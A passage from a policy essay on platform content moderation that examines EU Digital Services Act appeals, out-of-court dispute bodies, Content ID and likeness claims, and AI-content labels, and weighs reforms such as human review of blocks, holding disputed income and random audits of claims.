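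Trusted rights holders can get uploads blocked faster. The platform must block an upload while it considers their complaint if a person has checked the upload and found that it seriously harms the work's commercial value. The law also requires that claimants who repeatedly make false blocking requests be suspended. After a false request over a public-domain work, the platform must try not to block that work again.

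There seem to be no public figures on how often German uploaders use the flag or use it correctly. The design is still a useful model, but its limits on clip length would not work for faces, because three seconds of fake video showing a senator taking a bribe can be enough to do the damage. The flag and the one-week deadline would transfer better.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers many kinds of moderation besides copyright. A platform that removes or demotes a post must give its reasons and disclose whether software made the decision. The user can appeal to the platform for free within six months, and the platform can't let software alone decide the appeal. Platforms must also warn, and then suspend, people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices or complaints.

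The largest platforms have extra duties. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes how the European Commission can designate services that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Companies that run designated services must pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers data on systemic risks.

A user who disagrees with a platform can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, platforms and users must engage with these bodies in good faith, but the decisions don't bind either side.

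### How often reviewers overrule platforms

Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These nearly 50 million corrections are strong evidence that an easy appeal helps many people. As with Content ID disputes, the 30% covers only appealed decisions, so it isn't an error rate for all decisions.

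The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the busiest. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that about 19,600 were initially eligible and that reviewers could examine the content in nearly 5,000 decisions.

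| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves, on appeal | First two years of the DSA | 30% |
| Outside bodies, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | October 2025 to September 2026 | 74% |

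Scam cases explain only part of the rise from 59% to 74%. The Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 reported scams that platforms had left up, but without those cases it would still have overruled platforms about 71% of the time.

Most of these reversals are of decisions to leave content up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March, gives a reversal rate of 63% for content that platforms left up and 52% for content they removed. The Centre reviewed over 2,100 cases about content left up and fewer than 600 about content removed. So the 74% doesn't show that three-quarters of contested removals are wrong.

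In the year to March, the Centre decided about 88% of its 10,285 cases for the user, but in 7,378 of them the platform had not supplied the content. The Centre then usually rules for the user by default. Such rulings may not persuade anyone, especially platforms that didn't take part.

Whether a ruling changes anything depends heavily on the platform. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a German dispute body where two of them work. Platforms ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, but the rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. In another case, someone had used AI to put a false voiceover on a newsreader's report about Ukraine. The Appeals Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI content, but TikTok had not removed it as of mid-April.

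The Centre took 65 days on average to decide a case. A photographer who wants a picture back can tolerate that wait, but it would be too long for a comedian whose satire about a senator is taken down ten days before an election.

### Do the duties cover likeness claims and AI labels?

The DSA's appeal rights apply when a platform restricts content for being illegal or breaking its terms, so they cover some of the new systems' errors better than others.

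| What the platform does | Does the uploader have DSA appeal rights? |
|---|---|
| Blocks a video after a likeness claim | Yes |
| Demotes a post for breaking a rule on AI disclosure | Yes |
| Adds an AI label and changes nothing else | Probably not |
| Excludes a song from royalties as fully AI-made | Unclear, if AI music doesn't break the platform's terms |
| Redirects a video's income after a Content ID claim | Unclear |

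The Act covers restrictions on payment, so a musician could argue that it covers her exclusion from royalties. YouTube could answer that it hasn't accused her of breaking a rule, since it still allows AI music. The question will stay open until a court or regulator decides it. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists five problems with the system, including uncertainty about which decisions qualify for it.

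Even someone with a clear right has to find a body that takes the case. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about copyright or impersonation, though since March 2026 it has accepted disputes about demotions and warning screens. The Commission lists bodies in Austria, Greece and Italy that handle intellectual property and privacy, and Germany's Platform Control as handling disputes over YouTube's terms. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, takes complaints about deepfakes. It also takes complaints about lost advertising income if the platform acted because it thought the content was illegal.

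YouTube has been slow to take part. AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reported that the Appeals Centre had received no help from the company. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the Centre and begun sending it content for review.

### Letting software find matches and people decide on blocks

The audit by Arnórsson and colleagues found that the matches were mostly accurate but many of the claims were wrong. One remedy is to let software report a match but require a person to approve any block. YouTube's likeness detection already works roughly this way, because someone has to complain before YouTube acts.

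Applying the rule to every Content ID claim would be very expensive. At one minute each, 2.5 billion claims would take about 42 million hours, or a year's work for some 23,000 people. At $20 an hour, that comes to more than $800 million a year, over half of what Content ID has recently paid to rights holders. But fewer than one claim in ten leads to a block, so checking only the blocks would cost at most a tenth as much. YouTube could split that cost with the owners who ask for blocks. Film studios would reasonably object to any delay when someone leaks a new film, but an exception for nearly complete copies would meet most of their concern.

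Likeness claims would take less work to review than copyright claims because there are probably far fewer of them. If YouTube received a million complaints a year (an invented number) and spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 93 reviewers. They could spend more of that time on videos that might be parody or news. Uploaders could flag these videos, as they do in Germany. Some would flag everything, so YouTube would have to withdraw the option from people who misuse it.

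A second review seems to work better when the reviewer has the uploader's explanation. User Rights passes the complainant's explanation to the platform before ruling, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform then granted what the complainant wanted. The rate varied from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Some platforms may have given in to avoid arguing, but many had probably misunderstood the post.

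### Who should be able to claim

Checking claimants' identities helps prevent impersonation, and giving new claimants fewer powers limits the damage a fraudster can do. YouTube's own figures support both measures, since abuse is much rarer on its restricted tools than on the public webform. Part of that difference must come from the kind of people YouTube admits to the restricted tools, so the checks may reduce abuse by less than the full difference.

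These restrictions hurt small rights holders, since many can't use Content ID directly. If YouTube admitted 100,000 more owners, and 100 of them were fraudsters who each took $50,000 a year, the fraud would total $5 million a year. The other 99,900 would have to gain about $50 each per year for the change to break even, and many independent musicians might not gain that much. One more fraudster on MediaMuv's scale would nearly double the loss.

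YouTube could lower the risk by widening access in steps. A new claimant might at first only see matches. After a few months it could collect money, which YouTube would hold for 90 days. It could block videos only after random checks had shown its claims to be reliable. Random checks would be a better test than a record of successful notices, which YouTube accused Pirate Monitor of manufacturing.

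Under a related scheme in the DSA, regulators approve expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must handle their notices first. The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026) assesses the scheme's early stages. Victims' groups could use this status to send notices on behalf of people who don't want to give a platform their ID. A strict identity check would otherwise exclude some of the people with the most urgent complaints. Civil-liberties groups may worry about giving approved organisations a faster route, but priority is a smaller privilege than a right to have content removed.

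### Leaving videos up during a dispute

Platforms could keep a disputed video online until someone has reviewed it, so that a false claim couldn't take down a comedian's video for the last week of an election campaign. Germany has adopted this rule for copyright, but of the proposals here, it would harm victims most. A fake advertisement that draws 10,000 views a day would get another 70,000 during a week-long dispute.

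Platforms already leave up a lot that they should remove. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported illegal content to large platforms and followed each complaint for *Rights Without Reach* (2025). The platforms removed only 57% of the content, even after HateAid had used every available remedy (cited in Arimont, 2026, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*). The share of HateAid's internal complaints that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. HateAid chose what to report, so the figures don't describe all complaints, but they make it hard to argue that platforms generally remove too much.

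Intimate images therefore need an exception. Platforms should remove them as soon as the victim reports them and review the case afterwards. There is a good argument for treating reported scams the same way, because people who send money to a fraudster rarely get it back. The Appeals Centre found violations in 86% of the scam cases it reviewed, so blocking first would usually have been right in those cases. But people had cared enough to pursue them, and ordinary scam reports are probably less reliable.

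For everything else, YouTube could keep the video up, mark it as disputed and decide within a week. It could also adopt Germany's faster route for trusted claimants, letting an enrolled person have a video blocked immediately if she has watched it herself and declares that it is causing serious harm. Her assistant couldn't use this power, and she would lose it if reviewers found that she had misused it. Performers would still object that a cloned song can earn most of its plays in its first week, and no rule can fully protect both the singer and the comedian during that week.

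### Holding the money

Content ID holds a video's income during a dispute, but an uploader who waits more than five days to dispute a claim loses what the video earned between the claim and the dispute. YouTube could instead hold the income from every new claim for its first 30 days. The pianist who disputes on the eleventh day would then recover all of her $100 instead of $30.

Rights holders would bear the cost, because they would be paid later. Content ID has recently paid out about $1.5 billion a year, so YouTube would be holding roughly $125 million at any time. At 5% interest, the delay would cost rights holders about $6 million a year in total. That is little for the major labels, but the delay might hurt a small label that needs the cash for rent. There is good evidence that the mechanism works, since YouTube already uses it. It would not help people who never object, or musicians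 whose songs a stranger has registered.

Holding money could matter more for AI music. Once YouTube has divided an excluded singer's share among everyone else in the pool, it can't easily get the money back. If it held her share until she'd had time to appeal, a successful appeal could restore her income as well as her eligibility. Other musicians would wait a little longer for a very small payment. A blocked video earns nothing, so there is no income to hold after a likeness block.

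### Equal paperwork

The NO FAKES Act would require a notary only for counter-notices. A fairer rule would require both sides to confirm their identity to the platform, sign electronically and make the same declaration under the same penalty. The platform would keep both addresses private unless a court ordered otherwise. That would have protected the Minecraft player who revealed his home address to Christopher Brady by filing a counter-notice.

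DSA appeals need no oath or home address, and the 165 million appeals suggest that people will use a simple process. But platforms make billions of moderation decisions, so the figure doesn't show how many more people object because the process is simple. Equal paperwork would mainly burden honest claimants, who would have to verify their identity. That would be easy for a record label but hard for a frightened teenager, so reports of intimate images should stay as simple as possible.

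Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), writing from the perspective of a partnership of online platforms, think objecting has become too easy. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, they argue that the fee system rewards volume over quality, because all eleven certified dispute bodies are free to users and platforms pay whether they win or lose.

Supporters of the present system point to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, which had reproduced the shortage of valid complaints. Providers' decisions became more accurate when the researchers added an outside dispute body, but its decisions were binding, and complainants paid a real fee that they got back only if they won. The final DSA made the decisions non-binding and the fee optional, and competition between the bodies has pushed the fee to zero. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence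 for the present system than for the one it tested.

Nearly half of the 8,749 cases that User Rights received were inadmissible, which supports the complaint about volume. But many of the people who filed them had misunderstood the scope of the system, and a fee would have made them pay for that mistake. A refundable fee of five or ten euros seems worth testing for companies and people who file many disputes. Even a small fee could deter ordinary uploaders who already doubt that a dispute is worth the trouble.

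### Penalties that reach careless claimants

Section 512(f) rarely deters false notices because victims have to prove what the sender knew. Under the DSA, a platform can suspend a frequent abuser without proving in court that the abuser lied. Suspension is quick and inexpensive, but it works only if the platform knows who the abuser is.

Another option is to charge claimants a fee for each dispute they lose, but the fee would have to be large. If a false Content ID claim earns 75 cents and uploaders successfully dispute one in a hundred of these claims, the fee has to be about $75 to make fraud unprofitable. Claimants lost 8.66 million disputes in 2025, so at $75 each they would have owed about $650 million, more than 40% of a year's payouts. They would surely correct their records to avoid much of that, but labels would fight the fee, and some small owners would stop making valid claims.

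Dispute records are also a poor way to identify fraudsters. On the same assumption, a company whose claims are all false loses disputes on 1% of them, compared with an average of 0.35% across Content ID. A company with a reversal rate of 1% might be a fraud, or it might be an honest company whose claims annoyed many reviewers. Checking fifty of its claims at random would soon show which. YouTube could do this for each large claimant every year, then suspend the fraudulent ones and recover the money they had collected. The checks would take staff time, and rights holders would have to produce contracts, but honest owners would not be charged for an occasional mistake.

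### Error rates from random samples

Random checks would also measure the share of all Content ID claims that are wrong, a figure missing from arguments about the system. The DSA already requires platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rates. But platforms have a lot of freedom to define an error, and could count only wrong matches.

A useful report would assess separately whether the match was right, whether AI made the content, and whether the platform should have acted. It would not need a large sample. If about 2% of claims are wrong, checking 3,000 chosen at random would estimate the error rate to within about half a percentage point. At half an hour per claim, that would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Smaller groups, such as classical or electronic musicians, would need separate samples.

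So cost is not a serious obstacle. Platforms would probably object that publishing an error rate invites lawsuits and bad headlines. They would probably also object, with more justification, that details about missed fakes would help people evade detection, but they could address this by publishing only the rates and withholding the methods.

### Independent test uploads

Outsiders can check a platform's figures with test uploads, as researchers did in the Content ID audit and the September 2026 test of AI labels. HateAid ran a similar test using reports of illegal content. These tests found errors that no dispute statistics would have shown, so outside testing is the best-proven proposal on the list.

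Volunteers could test likeness claims by posting genuine interviews, parodies and replicas of each other, with the replicas made with consent. YouTube's rules allow likeness claims on private videos, so the uploads could be kept private to limit the harm. But the test would be a poor guide to how rivals or offended politicians behave, because the volunteers would know about it. Testing the removal of intimate images with realistic material would be much harder to justify.

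Universities can afford tests on this scale, but researchers need permission. YouTube gave the Content ID auditors an extended upload quota, which it could refuse to the next team. The DSA gives approved researchers access to data but doesn't expressly protect test uploads, and even that access is contested. The Commission fined X €120 million partly for obstructing researchers, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government has joined the effort to overturn the fine. The Act's yearly audits don't fully replace outside tests, because the platform chooses and pays its auditor. A legal right to run harmless tests would help, provided that researchers register them with a regulator first, so that spammers can't pass off their uploads as research.

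### Appeals against AI labels

A wrong AI label can lose a photographer her audience even where the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives her no right to contest it. Platforms could let anyone challenge a label, including one based on accurate metadata. The fair result would often be a more exact label. The photographs that Meta labelled in 2024 already contained much of the information needed to write one.

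There is little evidence that such appeals work, because few platforms have offered them. They might also be expensive. If 1% of the 330 million AI labels that Instagram showed in a month were wrong and one in ten of the people affected appealed, Meta would receive 330,000 valid appeals a month. At five minutes each, it would need around 180 people to answer them. People whose pictures were correctly labelled would appeal too. Meta would pay for the reviews, and viewers might lose some accurate labels if reviewers were too generous.

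Musicians have a harder time proving that their work is human-made. Platforms could accept session recordings and project files as evidence, but shouldn't require them. For older music, a library catalogue or an original pressing would be enough if it showed that the song came out before music generators existed. That would have cleared all seven of the Twice a Man recordings from the 1980s without anyone listening to them.
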